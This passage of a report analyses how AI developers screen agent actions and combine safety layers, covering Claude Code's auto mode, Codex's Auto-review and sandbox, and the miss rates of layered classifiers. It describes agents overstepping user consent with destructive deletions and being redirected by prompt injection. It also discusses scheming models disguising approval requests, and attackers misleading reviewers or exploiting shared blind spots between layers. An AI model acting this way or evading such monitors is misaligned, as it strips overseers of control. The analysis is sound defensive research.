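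A strict programme also leaves out many defenders. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that a capability limited to 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry". He welcomed Fable 5 because everyone could use it on their own systems, although its classifiers blocked much of the work that made Mythos valuable to defenders. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) argues that Mythos widens the divide in cybersecurity, because customers need both approval and a large budget. It also objects that Anthropic sets the scope and sensitivity of safeguards its customers have to depend on, without any real public governance.

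### Review after the answer

Later review can catch some of what verification misses because it examines what people do with their access. This review requires records, but Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 caused a problem for business customers. Forrester points out that the rule overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept no copies of a customer's data, and that customers could not opt out. A company with strict confidentiality duties had to accept the storage or do without the models.

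With Fable 5.2, Anthropic began testing an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with customers including Salesforce and Stripe. Help Net Security reports that the system runs automated monitoring on prompts and responses stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Eligible customers can use the models without Anthropic retaining their data even before they adopt the system. Keeping the data with customers removes much of the privacy objection, but it may make misuse spread across several companies harder to detect, since no single company's records would contain the whole pattern.

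## Tables and classifiers that approve an agent's actions

When a model works as an agent, the developer has to stop a harmful action before it runs, because later review can uncover a pattern of misuse but can't restore a deleted database.

The simplest safeguard is to ask the user. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, and Codex asks before it does anything outside a restricted working area. But people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them and only 3% of individual requests, which suggests that they read the plans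 more closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts.

Both companies now let a second AI model answer these prompts in the user's place. OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, in April 2026. In August, Anthropic began making its version, auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

### Danger and consent

Checks on an agent's actions often protect the user, so the user's wishes matter much more than in Fable 5's cybersecurity table, where an attacker's wish for an exploit is no reason to supply one. For example, an agent should normally delete a database if its owner asks it to, but doing so would be disastrous if the owner had only asked it to free some disk space.

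A table for actions therefore has to cover both the possible damage and the user's consent. Consent can be hard to judge. In one example adapted from Anthropic's internal log of incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). The agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. In another example from the log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to a colleague.

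Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may be overeager, meaning it understands the task but goes further than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared server as a test server. A prompt injection may have redirected it, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned its classifier mainly for overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. Anthropic said at the time that it did not see models pursuing their own goals in practice.

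### Codex's sandbox and reviewer

By default, Codex runs in a sandbox where the agent can read files, edit them and run commands in the project folder, but can't use the network or write elsewhere. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the agent tries to do. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, some files inside the project folder are also read-only, including the project's version history and Codex's own settings.

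An organisation can add fixed lists of allowed and blocked actions to the sandbox. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) describes the lists it uses for its own engineers. Codex may run certain commands that only look up the state of servers and may connect to OpenAI's own websites. It may not connect to Pastebin, a public site for sharing text. It needs approval to connect to an unfamiliar site.

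The agent needs approval to act outside the sandbox, and Auto-review sends its request to a reviewer agent. The reviewer is also a Codex agent, but its only task is to decide whether one proposed action should run. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI separated the two roles in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. OpenAI optimises the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval request as an obstacle.

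The reviewer reads a shortened transcript with the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action proposed. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information without changing anything, but rarely does, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

The record of each review can include a risk level (low, medium, high or critical) and a level of user authorisation (unknown, low, medium or high), according to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026). OpenAI's documentation gives the rule that joins them, which makes this grid:

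| Risk of the action | Authorisation unknown | Authorisation low | Authorisation medium | Authorisation high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Allow if policy permits | Allow if policy permits | Allow if policy permits | Allow if policy permits |
| Medium | Allow if policy permits | Allow if policy permits | Allow if policy permits | Allow if policy permits |
| High | Deny | Allow only if this is enough and no deny rule matches | Allow only if this is enough and no deny rule matches | Allow unless a deny rule matches |
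| Critical | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny |

OpenAI requires "enough" authorisation for a high-risk action, but that requirement does not specify which of the four authorisation levels is enough. The high-risk row is therefore partly an interpretation. Unknown authorisation can hardly be enough and high authorisation presumably is, but the levels between them are less certain.

Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a fault in an online shop. If Codex asks to download a common testing tool, the reviewer would probably rate the risk as low and allow it, even though the user never mentioned the tool. If Codex asks to delete old order records, the reviewer might rate the risk as high and refuse, unless the user had asked for the deletion. If Codex asks to send customers' card numbers to an unknown website and the reviewer rates the risk as critical, it refuses even if the user has consented.

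The grid is a static risk table, and a programmer can write its rule in a few lines. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the right cell, because the reviewer has to work out what a command would do to a system it can't fully see and what a person meant by a short instruction.

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reason. It tells the agent to find a materially safer approach or ask the user, and not to use a workaround to get the same result. After three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, Codex stops the agent's turn. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve one retry of that exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can refuse it again. If the reviewer fails or takes too long, the action doesn't run.

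### The April 2026 figures

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer examined the other 720, approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. Under manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times instead of three. The proportions depend on the kind of work and on how an organisation sets up its sandbox.

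The snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have stopped. To estimate how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions, OpenAI used test cases with known answers and measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denied. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections.

The second figure covers only injections meant to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall dropped to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed most of the missed cases because these were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. They may be right, but then the lower figure depends on where the line between medium and high risk is drawn.

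OpenAI also tested the reviewer on requests that its own staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. If people approve prompts without reading them, some of the remaining 0.9% were probably correct refusals rather than false positives.

### Claude Code's three tiers

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first is a fixed allowlist of tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and search, plus any rules the user has added. These actions run without review. The second tier covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also run without review because the user can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else, including commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, goes to a classifier.

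Codex lets the agent run almost any command inside the sandbox without review because the operating system limits the damage. Claude Code's auto mode doesn't depend on a sandbox, so its classifier has to examine even routine commands unless one of the user's own rules covers them.

The classifier is a language model with written instructions. In the first published version it was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The instructions contain more than 20 block rules, which Anthropic groups as follows.

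| Group of block rules | Examples |
|---|---|
| Destroying or leaking data | Overwriting shared code history; mass-deleting cloud storage; sending internal data outside |
| Weakening security | Turning off logging; installing lasting access to a machine; changing the agent's own permissions |
| Crossing trust boundaries | Running code from an outside source; searching for usable passwords; sending data to a service the user never named |
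| Avoiding review or affecting other people | Changing the main version of the code directly; deploying to live systems; altering jobs the agent didn't create |

A short list of exceptions covers harmless actions that match a block rule, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement. The classifier checks the block rules first, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. It has to judge what an action would do, so if the agent writes and runs a script, the classifier evaluates the script's contents.

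Users can change the block rules and exceptions, and can list the company servers and accounts they trust. By default, the classifier treats only the code repository in use as trusted, so it may needlessly block an engineer from sending a report to her own company's storage until someone adds that storage to the list.

The user can override many of these rules, but the standard for consent is strict. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. By August, Anthropic had added "hard denies", which block an action even when the user requests it. Hard denies cover sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. They work much like the critical row in Codex's grid.

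### What the classifier reads

Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, because the agent might persuade the classifier by arguing that "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, where a prompt injection would normally appear.

In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on overeager actions when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results. When Anthropic removed the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

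OpenAI, by contrast, lets Codex's reviewer read the agent's visible messages and tool results. If an agent looks up a list of jobs and then cancels job 123, Codex's reviewer can check the list to see whose job it was. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't see the list, can't tell whether the agent found the number or made it up. But the messages and tool results that Codex's reviewer reads can also mislead it.

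Experiments in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) suggest that misleading text can make a model miss harmful instructions. Ray asked 11 language models to score how risky various instructions were, then added one short misleading phrase to the text and asked again. The phrase didn't change what the instruction would do, but it raised the miss rate for harmful instructions by 20 to 60 percentage points in eight of the models. Ray didn't test Auto-review or auto mode, which both have much more detailed instructions than the single prompt in this experiment.

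The agent still reads every tool result, so Anthropic scans the results for signs of prompt injection before they reach it. If the scan finds something suspicious, Claude Code adds a warning telling the agent to rely on what the user actually asked for. To succeed, an attacker would have to evade the scan, mislead the agent and get it to propose an action that the classifier allows.

When one agent delegates a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so any action in that instruction looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier at the handover, while the task's connection to the user's request is still visible. It runs the classifier again when the second agent returns its results, because something that agent read may have redirected it, but at that point the classifier can only add a warning.

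### Auto mode's error rates

The classifier is a cascade, like those for chat. The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage examines the same material and reasons before deciding.

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real cases in which Claude had been overeager, and on synthetic attempts to send data outside.

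| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the needless blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

A false positive rate of 0.4% still affects many long sessions. If an agent makes 200 calls that reach the classifier, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one needless block is 1 − 0.996^200, or about 55%. Claude Code therefore doesn't end the session after a block. Like Codex, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, Claude Code stops and asks the user. At Gusto, which adopted auto mode, about 10% of sessions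 included at least one block.

The 17% miss rate is the most important number in the table and also one of the least precise. It represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed. However, Claude had really attempted these actions, whereas OpenAI's 90.3% recall comes from synthetic cases, so the two companies' figures can't show which system is better.

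In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the shared history of the code. The classifier identified this as destructive but treated the user's request as permission. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that one approval as general permission.

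On Codex's grid, the classifier had picked the right row but the wrong column. A longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't correct this, because the classifier had already identified the commands as dangerous. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions but found no revision whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

Ray's experiments show how much judgments of consent can vary between models. He made 123 pairs of cases with identical actions and wording, but in one case the instruction came from the user and in the other it came from an untrusted tool result. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and scored the rest as ties, and one with half a billion never distinguished the two versions. These pairs tested a simple question, whether the user had given the instruction at all. Anthropic's misses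 were harder cases because the user had said something relevant, and the classifier had to decide how much that authorised.

### Auto mode and human reviewers

Interpreting a 17% miss rate requires knowing how often people miss dangerous actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command to record whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command.

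The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers blocked only six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed 110. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the study's design limits what can be concluded from it. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it. A programmer in charge of a company's live database would probably read more carefully. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier that recognises danger well but has trouble judging consent. The study counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't compare how often people and auto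 mode block harmless ones.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had requested it. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The comparison uses real work with real consequences, but users chose their own mode, so those who used manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Errors by the grading model could also affect both figures.

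Before the results came out, Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack". That claim is somewhat stronger than the study supports, since auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 clearly dangerous commands. The results do support the conclusion that auto mode is safer than approving prompts without reading them. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

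### Outside tests that Anthropic arranged

Anthropic asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for attacks that auto mode would miss. After receiving a set of successful attacks, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, including whether a code repository was public and whether the user had unsaved work that a command might destroy. Apollo then tested the classifier again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

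The repair also suggests a way around the dispute over what a classifier should read. An agent could wrongly claim that a repository is private, but Claude Code can check the status itself and pass the answer to the classifier, which then has useful context without relying on the agent's account.

A second company, Trajectory Labs, compared auto mode with Codex's Auto-review in a test that Anthropic commissioned. It built 72 prompt injection scenarios and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

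| Models and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

The results are much more informative about the models than about auto mode. Claude resisted almost every attack even without the classifier, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Auto-review made a bigger measurable difference, reducing successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol by about 69%, but attacks on that model succeeded much more often to begin with.

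The Codex result is also much worse than expected from OpenAI's own figures. If Auto-review had stopped 99.3% of the attacks that succeeded with full access, only about 0.13% of all attacks would have succeeded. These attacks may have been harder to recognise than OpenAI's, or some may never have reached Auto-review, which examines only actions that need approval. OpenAI's models did worse on tasks in a web browser, and Trajectory Labs had built its own browser connection for the test, so the safeguards in each company's browser extension were absent.

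The comparison was uneven in other ways. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so one might expect them to work better against Claude than against GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran GPT-5.6 Sol at "max" reasoning effort and the Claude models at "high". The test used software versions from 17 July, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

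### Actions that nobody checks

The published error rates cover only the actions the classifier checks. Exempt actions skip the classifier, so a dangerous exempt action gets through no matter how good the classifier is.

In auto mode, the most important exemption is for edits inside the project folder. An edit to a program's source code usually does nothing until someone runs the program, and the user can reverse it. But some projects also contain files that control live systems. If a company's software automatically applies any change to a file that lists its servers, an agent that deletes a line from that file may shut down a server. Version control would let the company restore the line but wouldn't undo the outage.

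Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks that left it deliberately unclear what the user had authorised. Across 128 scenarios, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of those actions were edits to project files, which the classifier never examined. The result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous cases and counted actions that bypassed the classifier. It also dates from April, before Anthropic strengthened auto mode. But the table exempts project-file edits from the classifier's review, so improving the classifier alone wouldn't catch them.

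As of June 2026, nearly half of active Claude Code command-line users had also written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data. If these rules stayed in force, some of the most dangerous commands would bypass the classifier, so auto mode ignores rules that it recognises as too broad. It keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

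Codex has the same problem. In OpenAI's internal traffic, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. One user had a standing rule that let Codex start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. OpenAI advises people to write narrow rules and to extend the sandbox to folders they often use, so that the reviewer has fewer routine requests to examine.

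Codex's sandbox exempts most actions, 9,280 out of 10,000 in the April snapshot. The risk is limited because an action inside the sandbox normally can't reach the network or anything outside the project. The agent can still damage the project itself, for example by deleting work the user hasn't saved to the version history.

### Content filters and tool calls

Ray tested whether Meta's Llama Guard 3, a filter for harmful text, could also screen an agent's actions. On a set of 60 tool calls, some of which violated typical workplace policies, it flagged 85% of the violations and 9% of the acceptable calls. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, it flagged only 54% of the injected instructions and wrongly flagged 10% of the users' legitimate ones.

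Ray concludes that categories of harmful content transfer only partly to the policies an agent should follow. This is probably because injected instructions often concern ordinary activities. For example, "Send this file to Anna" contains nothing a content filter would normally look for, but it is harmful if the user never asked for it and Anna is a thief.

The lower percentage comes from only 35 injected instructions, of which Llama Guard 3 caught about 19. In that test, Ray gave the model the instructions without the tool calls or the earlier conversation, while the 85% came from actual tool calls. The lower result therefore shows that the model did poorly when the words alone didn't reveal the harm, not that it fails on tool calls in general.

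Ray also tested what happens after a block, which matters for Codex and Claude Code because both let the agent try again. He ran an agent through 949 AgentDojo tasks with and without a strict classifier, this time a general language model instead of Llama Guard. The classifier reduced successful attacks from 45 to four, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18%. In a separate run of 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the classifier and five succeeded only with it. In those five, the block changed what the agent did next and led it into an attack. A developer who tests the classifier only on a fixed list of actions would miss this effect.

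### Limits that OpenAI acknowledges

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a security guarantee. In OpenAI's own tests, people and automated attackers misled the reviewer into approving commands without the user's consent. The company is fixing these cases but doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees. A reviewer that interprets requests may always misread one, so it can't rule out certain actions entirely, as a sandbox can.

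They also warn that Auto-review offers no protection against scheming, in which a model hides its real intentions while pursuing a goal of its own. Such a model could write an approval request that looks harmless, or cause damage inside the sandbox, where actions aren't reviewed. An overeager agent, by contrast, usually takes dangerous actions openly because it has no reason to disguise them.

Anthropic's design has a small advantage here, since a scheming agent can't use its explanations to mislead a classifier that never reads them. The classifier could block an openly dangerous step, but it would be unlikely to stop an agent that reached its goal through steps that each looked like ordinary work. Both companies point to chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks an agent's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, as a separate safeguard for such cases.

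## Whether several layers are safer than one

Chain-of-thought monitoring would add another layer to a stack that already has several. OpenAI writes in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it stacks safeguards to create "safety through redundancy". The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically combine complementary layers. Whether an extra layer makes a system safer depends on how the developer combines it with the others and whether it misses the same cases they do.

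### Two ways to join layers

A developer with two safety layers can block a request when either layer flags it, or only when both do. Let m1 and m2 be the layers' miss rates, and f1 and f2 their false positive rates. Suppose their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one layer doesn't change the probability of a mistake by the other.

If either layer can block, a harmful request gets through only when both miss it, but a harmless request has two chances of being blocked:

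misses = m1 × m2

false positives = f1 + (1 − f1) × f2

If the second layer has to confirm the first layer's flag, a harmful request gets through when the first layer misses it, and also when the first layer catches it and the second clears it:

misses = m1 + (1 − m1) × m2

false positives = f1 × f2

The table applies these formulas to two layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones.

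| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One layer alone | 10% | 1% |
| Either layer can block | 1% | 1.99% |
| Both layers must agree | 19% | 0.01% |

Refusal training and a content classifier can each stop a harmful answer on their own, so they count as two layers of protection. In a cascade, the second stage usually examines only what the first stage flagged, so the cascade can't have a lower miss rate than its first stage alone. Counting those two stages as two layers is therefore misleading.

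A cascade can still be safer than one classifier with the same false positive rate, because its first stage can have a much lower threshold. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on recorded attacks, with each system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. One cascade used the probe to choose which exchanges to send to a small external classifier, then averaged the two scores. It stopped more attacks than the small classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the compute.

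### What auto mode's second stage releases

The published figures for Claude Code's auto mode give only the first stage's error rates and those of the whole cascade. The second formula gives the missing rate, the share of correct flags that the second stage clears. For overeager actions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the whole cascade missed 17%:

0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × m2

m2 is therefore about 0.11, so the second stage released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The same calculation works for the synthetic data leaks. For harmless actions, the false positive rate fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, so about 5% of the first stage's mistaken flags survived.

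| Type of action | Flagged by the first stage | Share of those flags that the second stage cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 8.5% | 95% |
| Overeager | 93.4% | 11% |
| Synthetic data leak | 98.2% | 4% |

The second stage is good at telling these groups apart. If one in 500 actions that reach the classifier is overeager, about 2% of the first stage's flags would be correct, compared with about 29% of the flags that remain after both stages.

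The improvement makes the system somewhat less safe. In the same example, the second stage prevents about 390 needless blocks for every extra dangerous action it releases. A needless block usually means the agent just has to try once more, so this seems acceptable if the dangerous action would have deleted a spare copy of some code, but not if it would have destroyed a company's only customer database. A developer could use the second stage for most actions and, for a few that nobody can undo, block whatever the first stage flags.

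The sample has only 52 overeager cases, so the 11% is even less certain than the 17%. It represents five or six of the roughly 49 actions that the first stage caught, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%. Anthropic also used this sample to tune the first stage, so its miss rate on new cases may be higher than 6.6%.

### When layers miss the same cases

Multiplying the layers' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if their errors are independent. Suppose two layers each check the same 1,000 harmful requests, either layer can block a request, and each misses 100. If their errors are independent, the second layer misses ten of the 100 that the first missed, so 1% get through. If both layers miss the same 100, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

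A formula that works in both cases is:

misses = m1 × c

Here c is a conditional error rate, the share of the first layer's misses that the second layer also misses. If the errors are independent, c equals m2. Developers usually publish a figure closer to m2, measured on a general set of harmful cases, but users' safety depends on c.

The two numbers can differ greatly. Codex's Auto-review missed only 0.7% of OpenAI's synthetic prompt injections, but in the Trajectory Labs test, about 31% of the attacks that got past GPT-5.6 Sol also got past Auto-review or never reached it. The two tests used different attacks, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from shared errors.

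Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 professional testers is a more direct test because people and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands. Auto mode missed 116 of them, or 11.0%. The testers approved 85% of the commands that auto mode caught and 95% of those it missed (110 of 116), a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. If either the tester or auto mode could have blocked a command, the combined miss rate would have been 10.4%, barely better than auto mode alone. The testers would have added little because they approved most of the dangerous commands, especially those that auto mode missed.

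Layers can share misses even when nobody has copied one from the other, because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain, and each layer misses 2% of them. The other 10% are well disguised, and each layer misses 82% of those. Each layer then misses 10% overall:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10

Even if the two layers' errors are independent within each group, their combined miss rate is far above the expected 1%:

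0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068

An attacker who learns to send only disguised requests gets past both layers even more often, 67% of the time. The layers haven't changed, but their average miss rate no longer applies to the requests they receive.

The choice of attacks can greatly affect the results of a safety test. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's testers tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each of four models. On xAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random attacks (about 6%) worked as universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the expert-guided ones (77%). On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of the random attacks (about 2%) and 231 of the expert-guided ones (46%) did. Neither kind of attack produced a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so expert guidance helps only if the safeguards have weaknesses that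 the available techniques can exploit.

An attacker can also get past a system with a low miss rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer notices and closes the account after 20 attempts, the chance is 18%. Monitoring can therefore make the other layers more effective even though it doesn't stop any individual answer. It works less well against people who spread their attempts over many accounts.

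FAR.AI points out that attackers can also move to another company's model. If four models could each give the same dangerous help, and each independently has a 90% chance of stopping a given attacker, the chance that all four stop him is only about 66%. One company's extra layers do little to prevent this kind of misuse unless its model can do something the others can't.

### A gap that every classifier inherits

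Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for one fault that disables several safeguards at once. In the systems described here, the most distinctive common cause is the risk table. If a company omits a harmful activity from the table, it won't train any of the classifiers based on that table to detect the activity.

Let g be the share of harmful requests that the table leaves out or wrongly permits. If two independent layers enforce the same table, and neither recognises anything outside it, then:

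misses = g + (1 − g) × m1 × m2

With g at 5% and both miss rates at 10%, the total is 5.95%. A third layer that also misses 10% would reduce this to about 5.1%, but no number of layers would bring it below 5%. At that point the company would gain much more by correcting the table than by training another classifier.

Under an established approach to safety, this would be a serious weakness. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal a safety team might set. Three classifiers built from one table could each work perfectly and still miss this goal, because one wrong row in the table is a single failure. Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier AI developers have so far made comparatively little use of reliability engineering, the field that studies such failures.

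The same problem occurs with auto mode's exemption for edits inside the project folder, since no extra classifier stage would see those edits.

A misplaced row also causes false positives that a confirming layer can't remove. When Fable 5 launched with nearly all of biology restricted, a second classifier following the same rule would probably have confirmed the block on "What is protein?". The formula f1 × f2 holds only if the two layers make unrelated mistakes, so it doesn't apply when both correctly follow a rule that is too broad.

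A classifier can sometimes recognise harms that its training examples left out. Claude's self-assessment recognised most cyberattacks and fraud without training examples of either, so it could find harmful uses missing from the risk table. Using this ability to block requests is harder, because a classifier that goes beyond its examples may also refuse work that the table allows. Sending such cases to human reviewers, who could then revise the table, avoids that problem.

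Different layers can also run on related models. Codex's reviewer is another Codex agent, and auto mode uses one Claude model to check another. In August 2026, OpenAI said it expected models soon to do most security work, including defending against other models, which would let its safeguards keep pace as models improve. But if the attacking and defending models come from the same developer and learned from similar data, they may also share some blind spots. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens, because the number of layers doesn't show it.

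### Layers that examine different evidence

Two layers are less likely to miss the same cases if they use different evidence. Auto mode's two stages read the same material, so the second stage's reasoning can correct a hasty judgment but can't supply missing facts.

In Anthropic's weapons safeguards, the probe uses the main model's internal activity and the external classifier reads the text, so the pair draws on more varied evidence than two external classifiers do. That probably explains why their scores agree less and why averaging them stops more attacks. All of these classifiers learned from the same kind of examples, so Cunningham and colleagues infer that the probe uses signals the external classifiers don't.

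The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which compares how two classifiers order the same attacks from least to most suspicious but doesn't directly measure shared misses. Two classifiers could rank thousands of ordinary attacks quite differently and still miss the same ten expert ones. The recorded attacks also came from people trying to beat earlier safeguards, not this pair. Anthropic's later live red-teaming is better evidence of how the pair fares against people trying to beat it, but it tested the whole system and can't show how much of the protection came from combining the two classifiers.

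The live system also uses the external classifier less than the averaging test did, running it only on exchanges the probe flags rather than on every exchange. An attack that the probe fails to flag therefore never reaches the external classifier, which might have detected it.

Layers that use different evidence can still share the same gaps if they were trained on the same rules. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe to reproduce the scores of a larger classifier, which had learned from the rules in the constitution. If the constitution wrongly described a dangerous technique as harmless, the probe and the external classifier would probably both learn the mistake.

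Dividing the evidence between layers can also weaken them. Red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often in Anthropic's exchange classifier as in the older pair that checked prompts and answers separately. This suggests that one layer that checks prompts and answers together can be safer than two that each check only part of the conversation. But the testers found only two such vulnerabilities in the new design, and a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The exchange classifier also used a larger model to check answers than the old design did, which could explain some of the difference.

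Auto mode divides the evidence more usefully between its scan for prompt injection and its action classifier. Anthropic argues that these two layers "compound", because text that fools the scan can't directly fool the classifier. The reasoning is sound, but the scan only adds a warning, and if the agent disregards it, the classifier is the only one of the two that can stop the action. Anthropic's account also gives no miss rate for the scan, so readers can't use it to calculate the layers' combined effect.

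A sandbox and a reviewer probably share even fewer weaknesses. Persuasive text might convince a reviewer that an upload is safe, but it has no effect on an operating system that blocks network access. A mistake in the network settings might open the sandbox without making the reviewer easier to persuade. This independence protects the user only where both layers apply, and the sandbox no longer limits an action once the reviewer allows it to run outside the sandbox.

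### Which layer stops the request

A system can have several layers and still depend almost entirely on one. In Anthropic's automated tests from 2025, about 86% of the jailbreak attempts would have succeeded if the classifiers had failed. Cunningham and colleagues cite this earlier work as evidence that the strength of the whole system depends largely on its classifiers.

Against prompt injection, a model's own training can matter more than the safeguards around it. In the Trajectory Labs test, users of Anthropic's latest models depended mainly on that training, not on auto mode, for protection from the attacks.

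Public rankings often test a model and its safeguards together. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that scores models on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. The company tests proprietary models through their developers' services, including any safeguards that run there. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own computers without separate safety classifiers. This realistically reflects what a motivated attacker would face, but it means the index compares proprietary models plus their classifiers with open-weight models alone.

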